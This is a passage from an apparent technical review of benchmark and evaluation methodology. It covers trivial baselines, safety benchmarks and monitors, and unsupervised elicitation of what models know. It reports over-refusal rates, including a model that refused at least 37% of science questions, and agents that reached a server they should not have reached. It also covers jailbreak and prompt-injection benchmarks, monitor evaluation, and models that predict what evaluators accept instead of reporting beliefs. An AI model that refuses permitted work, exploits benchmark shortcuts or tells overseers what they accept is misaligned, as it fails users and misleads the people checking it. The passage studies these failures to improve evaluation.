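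These judges examine records of what agents did rather than choose the better of two replies. The results are encouraging, but they do not show that a current preference judge would resist a constant reply designed to mislead it.

The safest remedy is to score against a known answer or end state where one exists. Zhang and colleagues classified the scorers of nine agent benchmarks, and they classified five of them only by reading the code. Seven scorers mainly checked the outcome or a formal specification. ToolBench's relied mainly on a language-model judge, and ComtradeBench's fit neither description.

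### Rescaling the score

The skill score gives a simple correction for a trivial floor. If doing nothing scores 38% and a model scores 50%, the model has covered

(0.50 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) = 0.12/0.62 = 0.19

of the available range. If several trivial agents pass, the evaluator should use the best of them. Against the agent that outputs all the data, which scores 40%, the same model covers only 17% of the range.

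Even a low score for a trivial agent matters on a hard benchmark. El Filali and Bedar recommend that new benchmarks start with frontier models scoring between 0.1% and 10%. If an agent that does nothing scores 4.3%, a model that scores 10% has covered only 6% of the range between that score and 100%, and a model that scores 4% has done worse than the agent that does nothing.

The maximum score may need correcting too. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section. A perfect agent could then pass only 33 of the 46, or 72%, so the formula should use 0.72 instead of 1 as the maximum for that section.

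### Why removing the faulty tasks can be better

The rescaled score equals a model's success rate on the sound tasks only if the model passes every faulty one. A real agent often fails tasks that an idle agent passes, for instance by granting a refund that it should have refused. Let t be the share of tasks that doing nothing passes, a the model's success rate on those tasks and s its success rate on the others. The raw score is ta + (1 − t)s, and the rescaled score is

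[ta + (1 − t)s − t]/(1 − t) = s − t(1 − a)/(1 − t).

The last term penalizes the model for each faulty task it fails. The table shows three models with the same raw score when t is 38%.

| Success on faulty tasks | Success on other tasks | Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | 50% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 0% | 81% | 50% | 19% |

Rescaling rates these models as equal, although one succeeds on four times as many sound tasks as another. Removing the faulty tasks gives them scores of 19%, 50% and 81%. Removing tasks can also change the models' ranking, whereas rescaling cannot, because it applies the same linear formula to every model.

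The same calculation shows why GPT-4o's 35% on τ-bench does not mean it was useless. Its rescaled score is −5%, but its success rate on the tasks that need action cannot be negative. If it passed half of the tasks that need no action, it passed about 26% of the rest.

Removing these tasks would leave only 31 of the 50 airline tasks, so a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. It would also remove the tasks that test whether an agent can refuse, so an agent that granted every request would score higher than it should.

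Repairing the tasks avoids both problems, but requiring the agent to state its refusal is not enough. That would exclude the silent agent but not one that refuses every request, which is a larger problem for safety benchmarks. The paired design for image questions works here too. Each impossible request gets a nearly identical partner that the agent should grant, such as the same cancellation with a refundable ticket, and the agent earns credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing or refuses everything then scores zero. Rescaling remains useful for old results when only total scores are available.

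### Checks before release

A benchmark maker can find most of these faults with a few cheap runs before any model is tested:

1. Run agents that do nothing, submit an empty file, give the same reply every time, and act at random. Use the same checker and the same number of attempts as for real models.
2. Submit a well-formed but wrong answer and a reference solution. The first should fail and the second should pass.
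3. Examine every task on which one of these runs gives an unexpected result, and repair or remove the task.
4. Publish the trivial agents' scores for each task.
5. Repeat the runs after every change to the tasks, tools, scaffold or checker.

One run per task is usually enough for an agent that does nothing, unless the judge or a simulated user behaves randomly. A random agent needs more runs. If it passes a task 5% of the time, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass. When a benchmark counts a task as solved after any one success, allowing more attempts also raises the random agent's pass rate. With ten attempts, it would pass the same task 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of the time.

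Per-task scores matter because an average can hide a serious fault. The do-nothing agent passes more than a third of τ-bench's airline tasks, but would score about 16% on the airline and retail tasks combined. Per-task results also let users remove faulty tasks from models' scores themselves.

Scripts that follow a fixed rule are also useful baselines. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues cut an agent's remaining budget of download requests partway through a task. Three models retrieved between 4.6 and 8.7 percentage points less of the data than under steady conditions, while a script that retried every failed request lost 9.6 points. Most of the models' loss therefore came from the smaller budget, and their decisions only reduced it. Without the script for comparison, the loss might have looked like the result of poor decisions under pressure.

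Unexpectedly consistent success is another warning sign. While revising CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents passed one type of task in every trial run. The agents could reach a server that should have been closed to them, and blocking their access lowered their success rate by 10%.

The checks need to be repeated because a repair can introduce new faults, and OSWorld's tasks broke without anyone editing them. Shao and colleagues also advise a new audit whenever the agents change, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed. After repairing a task, Luo and colleagues confirm that the reference solution still gets full credit, run new attempts and judge any passes by the original standard. They do not treat the repaired task as ready for use unless an agent can pass it legitimately.

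### Whether benchmark makers run these checks

The available evidence suggests that, until recently, few benchmark makers reported how a trivial agent scored. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks for such a score and gave credit to only one, the general-assistant benchmark GAIA. GAIA had tested a search engine, which does far more than an agent that takes no action. Six of the ten reported human performance, which is much more expensive to measure. World-model papers rarely report a copying baseline either.

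The count covers only what benchmark makers published. Some may have run trivial agents privately, and practice may have improved since 2025. Reporting the result takes little space. In an example report for BIRD, a benchmark for database queries, Zhu and colleagues say in two sentences that they ran an agent that does nothing and it scored 0%.

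## Safety benchmarks that constant behaviour can pass

An agent that refuses every request gets full marks on a safety test that contains only harmful requests. So does a monitor that flags everything, if evaluators count only the unsafe acts it catches, and a model that always answers "I don't know", if they count only wrong answers. Evaluators need a second measurement to expose these behaviours.

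| Constant behaviour | What looks perfect | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | refusal of harmful requests | refusal of harmless requests |
| Flag every case | share of unsafe cases caught | false alarms on safe cases |
| Always answer "I don't know" | number of wrong answers | number of correct answers |
| Call every case safe | number of false alarms | share of unsafe cases caught |

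Evaluators can subtract the rate of refusals or flags on harmless cases from the rate on harmful ones. The difference, called Peirce's index, is zero for any constant behaviour.

### Refusing harmless requests

Models with safety training often refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. XSTest and OR-Bench are collections of such prompts.

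*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used OR-Bench to measure how often 21 models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. The refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with the compliance rate on harmful ones (r = −0.032). If models differed only in how cautious they were, the correlation would be strongly negative, so they probably also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But with 21 models, the 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.46 to +0.41, so a moderate trade-off is still possible.

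Wang, Han and colleagues ran XSTest in their July 2026 audit of safety benchmarks (*Safety, or Just Capability?*). Every model refused at least 83% of the openly harmful prompts, so these prompts hardly separated the models. On the harmless prompts, Claude 3 Haiku refused 60%, o3-mini refused 30%, and no other model refused more than 15%. Even if Claude 3 Haiku refused every harmful prompt, its Peirce's index (the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones) would be only 0.40.

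Capability benchmarks can also reveal unnecessary refusals if evaluators count a refusal as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by Vals AI in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered whenever Claude Fable 5 refused. Together they scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the questions. Its average over the whole test suite fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the refusals barely showed in the average.

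### Flagging everything on R-Judge

In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The version that Wang and colleagues used has 301 unsafe records and 270 safe ones, and its main metric is F1. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with enough valid answers scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57.

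The table compares some of the models with the constant answer. Most of the figures are derived from the specificity (the share of safe records that a model labels safe) and balanced accuracy reported in the audit.

| Model | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96% | 0.70 | 0.52 |
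| o3-mini | 55% | 3% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Nemo | 46% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39% | 21% | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Llama 3.1 8B flags nearly everything, yet it has about the same F1 as o3-mini, which rarely raises a false alarm. Balanced accuracy separates them clearly. Specificity alone would be an unreliable replacement for F1, because a model that always answers "safe" has a specificity of 1.

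Wang and colleagues state that all five models with a lower F1 than the constant answer can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. This is doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku, whose balanced accuracy of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.02 and could easily come from guessing. Mistral Nemo and GPT-4.1 nano are clearly better than guessing, so F1 does rank a constant answer above models with some skill.

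### Agreement between safety benchmarks

The audit also covered InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output, and AgentHarm, which tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Eighteen models had results on these two benchmarks and R-Judge, and the three rankings differed widely, with a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score on AgentHarm, at 0.89, and the lowest specificity on R-Judge, at 0.04.

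AgentHarm's safety score is one minus the share of the harmful task that the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B's high score may therefore partly reflect a lack of ability. InjecAgent has a similar problem with invalid outputs. Only 116 of Llama 3.1 8B's 300 outputs were valid, and it scored 0.32 on those. Counting every invalid output as a successful attack lowers the score to 0.12. Counting every one as safe raises it to 0.74, and would give a score of 1 to an agent that produced only gibberish.

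In their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so the early result could easily have been chance. Even the 18-model estimate ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out.

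A developer who picks a model by its score on one of the three benchmarks might pick a different model using another. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so all three can be valid even though their results differ.

### Safety scores and capability

Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Across 20 models, MMLU scores had a correlation of +0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge, but only +0.16 with specificity. More capable models were mainly better at recognising unsafe records.

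They also compared capability with three outcomes from outside the benchmarks, and later added more models for two of those outcomes. The table gives the correlations, with the number of models in brackets.

| Outcome | Original models | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ordinary agent tasks | +0.60 (20) | not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
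| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Chance could explain both changes between the original and expanded sets, so these results are not firm evidence that more capable models are generally safer or less safe.

After adjusting for capability, the audit found no clear link between any of the three safety benchmarks and success on ordinary tasks, though the sample was too small to reliably detect correlations much below 0.6. AgentHarm did predict resistance to jailbreaks, with an adjusted correlation of +0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would do well on both. But AgentHarm scores had no correlation with refusal of XSTest's harmless prompts (−0.01, 17 models), which is some evidence that blanket refusal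 does not explain the result.

Most of these correlations are exploratory. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and tested the safety benchmarks only on models from 2024 and 2025. These limits don't affect the constant answer's F1 of 0.690, which depends only on the share of unsafe records.

### Weighing wrong answers against "I don't know"

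A model that always abstains gets a perfect score on a benchmark that counts only wrong answers. If the benchmark counts only correct answers, the model does better by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that such scoring is a major reason language models still make up facts.

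They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

so answering is worthwhile only if p is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 at t = 0.9. A model that always answers and is right 60% of the time would average 0.2, −0.6 and −3 points at these targets, while one that always abstains would score zero at all three. A model that answers only when its confidence exceeds the target can beat both.

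AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, deducts one point for each wrong answer. Its index, 100 × (correct − wrong)/(all questions), is a skill score in percent with constant abstention as the baseline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, where only three of 36 models scored above zero. They acknowledge that a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth.

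The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among questions a model did not answer correctly. If A is the accuracy and H the hallucination rate, the index equals 100 × [A − H(1 − A)]. The table uses this formula to fill in values that Jackson and colleagues do not state.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 4.8 |
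| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | −10 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but did worse than abstaining, because it answered wrongly on about half of all questions.

The best models now score far above zero. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model at 68%, but its index implies that it answers about 22% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same answers would score about 45 for Gemini and 2 for Fable, though both models might abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

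Rankings by hallucination rate alone still favour abstention. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. A model that small can probably answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them.

Training can also produce a model that always abstains. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r. Abstaining then gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below r. If that holds for every question, the best policy is to abstain every time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

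### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that always answers "safe" is right 99.99% of the time. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of safe ones is right only 99% of the time, and fewer than one in 100 of its alarms are real. The second monitor is still far more useful, because reviewers could find 90% of the harmful actions by checking about 1% of all actions.

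A safety test may also end without any failures at all. If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p at 95% confidence is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. In a system that handles a million requests a day, that would be 300 failures a day.

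The bound assumes that the trials are independent. If evaluators run 100 prompts 100 times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the prompt, the 10,000 runs provide only about as much information as 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3% instead of 0.03%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of trial tested. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request paired with one particular jailbreak text. With 50 requests, the formula gives an upper limit of about 6% on the rate at which these models fail to refuse under that jailbreak. But no model had a perfect score when results were averaged over three jailbreak texts.

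If an event has never occurred, its observed base rate is zero, so the usual baseline, climatology, always forecasts 0%. If the test contains no events either, this forecast gets a perfect Brier score, and the skill score of any other forecast is undefined because its denominator is zero.

One alternative is Laplace's rule, which starts from the assumption that all failure rates are equally likely and gives a forecast of 1/(n + 2) after n trials without a failure. For 10,000 trials this is 0.01%, a third of the upper limit. Both numbers depend mainly on how many trials the evaluators ran, so neither is good evidence of the true rate.

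An earlier system can also serve as the baseline. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 trials on average. A new system with the same failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, so that result is weak evidence of improvement. About 3,000 trials without a failure would be needed to bring that chance down to 5%.

To test a monitor, evaluators can stage harmful acts and calculate Peirce's index from its hit rate on those acts and its false alarm rate on ordinary activity. The hit rate is very uncertain when few acts are staged. A monitor that catches ten out of ten staged acts could still miss up to 26% of such acts. Real failures may also be harder to recognise than staged ones.

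### Finding the truth without labels

Sometimes nobody can check whether a model's answers are true. Researchers have therefore tried to find out what a model knows from its internal vectors, without any labelled answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
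2. Record the network's internal vector for each version. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" vector from the "No" versions.
3. Train a linear probe to turn each vector into a probability that the answer is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

Exactly one of the two answers is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. The loss therefore includes a consistency term,

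[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]².

A probe can make this term zero by always giving a probability of 0.5. To exclude that trivial solution, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term,

min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

which is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and zero when either of them is 0. The confidence term alone would allow a probe to give both answers a probability of 0, but the consistency term is then 1. If a probe gives every statement the same probability c, its total loss is (2c − 1)² + c². The minimum is 0.2, at c = 0.4, while a perfect truth detector has a loss of zero.

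The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The datasets had equal numbers of each answer, so a constant answer scores 50%. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever gave the higher accuracy. On a typical test set of 400 questions, this choice alone would raise a random guesser's expected score to about 52%.

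### Other features that satisfy the loss

Even with the constant 0.5 excluded, truth is not the only solution. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Let h be 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then (h − h)² = 0, and the confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0.

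The feature could be whether the question contains a certain word. It could even be the same for every question, so a probe that always answers "Yes" also has zero loss. Subtracting the averages in step 2 largely prevents a linear probe from learning this constant solution, because the probe's raw score then has the same average over the "Yes" and "No" versions.

The proof shows only that such solutions exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and many of them identified the added word perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict that opinion. Other unsupervised methods failed in similar ways, so changing this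 loss alone would not fix the problem.

### Recent work on unsupervised elicitation

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for labels that the model can each predict from the others. Giving every example the same label scores well on this, so they add logical rules, for example that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be true. That rule excludes labelling every answer true but still allows labelling every answer false. The search starts from a few random labels, which may help avoid this solution.

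Training on the resulting labels worked as well as training on correct labels for maths problems and common misconceptions. On an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model had no information about this preference.

Much simpler methods come close to these results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This recovered 53% to 93% of the gain from many correctly labelled examples, so much of the improvement came from showing the model what the task looked like. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples, while keeping them logically consistent, recovered 83% to 100% of the gain.

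Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method. On one dataset, the accuracy of the method's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a user without the correct labels would not have known when to stop.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods under harder conditions. When a prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. The methods were also nearly as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths.

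Rare harmful cases were also a problem here. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method that learned from them had an area under the ROC curve above 0.75 for distinguishing safe commands from malicious ones. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where no labels exist, such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

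*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) drops the consistency assumption. Its method uses no truth labels and looks for signs that a network recognises the correct option among several. Changing the network's activations along this recognition direction changed its answer, while a matched control did not. This is better evidence than probe accuracy alone that the network uses the signal. However, the paper notes that other researchers have altered activations so that probes detect nothing while the harmful behaviour remains.

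Training a model to report what it knows has a similar problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that could either report its beliefs or predict which answer its evaluators would accept. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both policies get a perfect score, but they can differ later on questions that the evaluators cannot check. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest policy. Such training might still produce an honest model, and the theorem does not cover methods that also examine the network's internals.

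## What a comparison with a baseline can and cannot show

A model that scores no better than a trivial baseline isn't necessarily degenerate. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The inputs contain useful information about the target.
2. The metric rewards a model for using that information.
3. The test has enough cases to show the improvement.
4. The baseline does not already use the same information.

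A model can fail to beat a trivial baseline without being degenerate. On a random walk, even the best possible model only matches the persistence baseline, which predicts that the next value will equal the current one. A short test also usually cannot distinguish a model that is slightly better than guessing from one that guesses.

A metric can fail to show that a model is useful. For example, a tide forecast could have the right height and rhythm but run a quarter of a cycle late, or about three hours. Over many cycles, its correlation with the real tide would be zero, the same as for random numbers, yet moving it three hours earlier would make it perfect. *Beyond Model Ranking* (Feng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a sine and a cosine wave.

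A model can match a baseline without being degenerate, because the baseline may itself predict well. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted families' household income six years ahead with an R² of 0.53. A regression on a single survey variable also scored 0.53. The more complex model was unnecessary, but it had clearly learned something about income.

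### Equal scores with different predictions

Two yes-or-no models that are each right 60% of the time disagree on 80% of cases if they are never wrong on the same case. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 48%. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that models trained on the same dataset can still disagree widely because training is partly random. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that equally accurate models can put the same patient in different risk groups and so lead to different treatment.

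Averages can also hide a pattern in the errors. Feng and colleagues tested five forecasting models on hourly electrical transformer data and found that all five had almost the same mean squared error when forecasting 96 hours ahead, between 0.381 and 0.391. When they sorted the cases of one variable by difficulty, the network TimesNet did better on the hard cases and the linear model DLinear was more competitive on the easy ones.

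For squared error, there is a simple way to check whether a model that ties with its baseline has learned something different. If f₁ and f₂ are the two forecasts, the error of their average is

(MSE₁ + MSE₂)/2 − (mean of (f₁ − f₂)²)/4.

If a model and a baseline have equal mean squared errors, the average of their forecasts has a lower error than either, by a quarter of the mean squared difference between the forecasts. An equal mixture of climatology and persistence therefore beats both when the two tie. A model that only adds random noise to the baseline does worse than the baseline, and so does the average of the two. On a small test set, a tie may be due to chance, so the evaluator should confirm the gain on new cases.

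### Estimating the best possible score

When a model ties with a constant prediction, an estimate of the ceiling helps to show whether the model failed or the target is unpredictable. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, put the ceiling into a skill score they call completeness:

(baseline's error − model's error)/(baseline's error − lowest achievable error).

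Suppose the baseline's error is 1.00 and the model's is 0.95, so the model's skill is 0.05. If the lowest achievable error is 0.94, the model has achieved 83% of the possible reduction in error (its completeness). If the lowest achievable error is 0.20, its completeness is only 6%.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that predicts the average training outcome for each exact combination of inputs. They found that a leading economic theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, even though its mean squared error of 67.38 looks large. For people's attempts to produce random sequences, the best model was only 24% complete.

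A lookup table needs many cases per combination of inputs to estimate the lowest achievable error accurately. If the outcomes for one combination have variance σ² and the table predicts the average of n of them, its expected squared error on a new case is σ²(1 + 1/n), while the lowest achievable is σ². With ten cases per combination, the estimate is 10% too high on average, which makes models look more complete than they are. With continuous inputs, combinations rarely repeat, so the method fails.

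If another model does better on the same data, the best achievable score must also be at least that high. The protein language models that did well on the amylase variants show that those data contain something to learn, though they don't show how much.

### Ceilings from repeated measurements

Neuroscientists often score a neural network by the correlation between its predictions and recorded brain responses. The recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. If the response to the stimulus has variance s, the noise has variance v, and researchers average n recordings of the same stimulus, the ceiling is

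√[s/(s + v/n)].

If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the ceiling is 0.45 for single recordings and 0.89 for averages of 16. A model's correlation of 0.40 is therefore near the ceiling for single recordings but less than half the ceiling for the averages. The technical duplicates in the cell experiments serve the same purpose.

Researchers have to estimate the signal variance from the recordings. One common method splits the recordings in half, computes the correlation r between the averages of the two halves, and estimates the ceiling as √[2r/(1 + r)]. For r = 0.6 this is 0.87. Leaving out the square root gives 0.75, which would make a model with a correlation of 0.80 appear to exceed the ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers often make this mistake.

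Maier and colleagues show that the usual estimates of the noise ceiling are too low when people's brains respond differently but consistently, because the methods treat those differences as noise. Including more people reduces the error for averaged responses, but not for two common methods that use single recordings. When the ceiling is too low, a failed model can appear to perform as well as the noise in the data allows. Noise shared between recordings makes the estimates too high, because the methods count it as signal.

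When only a lower bound on the ceiling is known, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval. For example, if a model scores 0.30 and the ceiling is at least 0.50, the model has achieved between 30% and 60% of the possible score.

Disagreement between human annotators limits accuracy in a similar way. If 60% of people would call a text angry and 40% would call it sad, no model can match a randomly chosen person's label more than 60% of the time, so the lowest possible error is 0.40. Estimating this minimum from three annotators' labels gives 0 when all three agree, which happens 28% of the time, and 1/3 otherwise. The average estimate is 0.24, far below the true value of 0.40.

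*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how much correcting for this bias matters. The study uses GoEmotions, a dataset with 27 emotions and about 3.4 annotators per text. The estimated share of one classifier's error that no model could remove ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.03, depending on the estimator. The only claim that passed Inoshita's robustness checks was that the share is at least about a third. A researcher who used just one of these estimators could have concluded either that the classifier could hardly be improved or that it had plenty of room to improve.

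### A spectral estimate for time series

A time series happens only once, so forecasters cannot repeat the measurement. Feng and colleagues estimate its predictability from its frequencies instead:

1. Take a stretch of history and the equally long stretch that followed, and subtract the mean from each.
2. Cut both into overlapping segments and use Fourier transforms to measure the power at each frequency.
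3. At each frequency, calculate the coherence, which is the share of the future's power that a linear filter could reproduce from the history.
4. Add up the unexplained power and the squared difference between the two means.

The result estimates the lowest mean squared error that a linear filter with fixed weights could reach. Predictability is one minus the ratio of this error to the variance of the future values. It was 0.75 to 0.83 on a dataset of electricity use and 0.23 to 0.35 on a dataset of weather measurements.

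The estimated error usually correlated with the models' actual errors at 0.8 or more, so it is useful for sorting cases by difficulty. An evaluator can then compare a model with its baseline separately on easy and hard cases. A tie with a constant baseline on highly predictable cases suggests that training failed, while a tie on unpredictable cases may be the best possible result.

Models can have errors below this estimated minimum, though. On transformer data sampled every 15 minutes, the estimate at 336 steps was 0.513, but all five models had errors between 0.365 and 0.429, including DLinear, itself a linear model, at 0.372. One likely reason is that the models learned from the whole training set, while the spectral method uses one stretch of data at a time.

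Low values are also hard to interpret. The default settings divide each stretch into only seven segments, so unrelated random noise would have an average coherence of about 1/7 by chance and a predictability of roughly 0.14. The method can also miss nonlinear patterns. For example, if a series starts between 0 and 1 and each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x), every value determines the next exactly. But successive values are uncorrelated, so a linear method finds almost nothing to predict. Feng and colleagues describe a nonlinear extension, but its results depend on which features the evaluator chooses.

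*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) objects to calling any outcome unpredictable, because predictability depends on the available information and better measurements may raise the ceiling. For example, Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a small survey predicted births better than a large population register, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. The objection is correct, but ceilings are still useful, because an evaluator deciding whether a model failed only needs the ceiling for the inputs the model had.

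### When a model beats the baseline

We also cannot infer much about what a model has learned from the fact that it beats a baseline. The October 2026 study by Cantrell and colleagues is a good example because it applied one procedure to 484 outcomes. They used data collected from birth to age nine on American children and their families to predict outcomes at age 15, such as health, schooling and income. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models on a sample of 2,121 families.

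The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than the training mean. These results are only weak evidence that the models were at fault, because on five outcomes from an earlier competition with hundreds of researchers, the new models scored about as well as the winning entries. The inputs may contain little information about most of these outcomes, though a larger sample or newer methods might reveal more.

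Cantrell and colleagues also compared each selected model with a regression on the single variable most strongly correlated with the outcome. They defined skill as the difference between the two R² values instead of a ratio. Median skill was 0.01, and 31% of outcomes had negative skill. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, median skill was only 0.06.

Skill could be negative even though the simple regression was one of the candidates, because Cantrell and colleagues chose each model on one part of the data and scored it on another. The candidate that won on the first part was sometimes worse than the simple regression on the second.

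The children's height at age 15 seemed to be an exception. The selected model had an R² of 0.62 and the baseline, which used only the child's sex, had 0.33, giving a skill of 0.29 as a difference or 0.43 as a ratio. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age nine to the baseline, its R² also rose to 0.62. The model had learned to predict height, but almost all of its advantage over the first baseline came from the child's earlier height, which is an obvious predictor.

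### Leakage and shortcuts

Leakage occurs when a model gets information about the test answers that it would not have in real use. Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 cases also appeared in training, including 30 of its 100 positives. A model that memorised those cases and answers "no" to everything else is right on 930 cases, compared with 900 for always answering "no". It finds 30% of the positives and has no false alarms, so its Peirce's index is 0.30. It beats every constant predictor by a highly significant margin, but on new cases it would always answer "no".

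Leaks can also come from the procedure. In a simulation from the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman generated 50 cases with 5,000 random features unrelated to the labels. They used all 50 cases to pick the 100 features most correlated with the labels before splitting the data to train and test a classifier. Its estimated error was 3%, although its true error was 50%.

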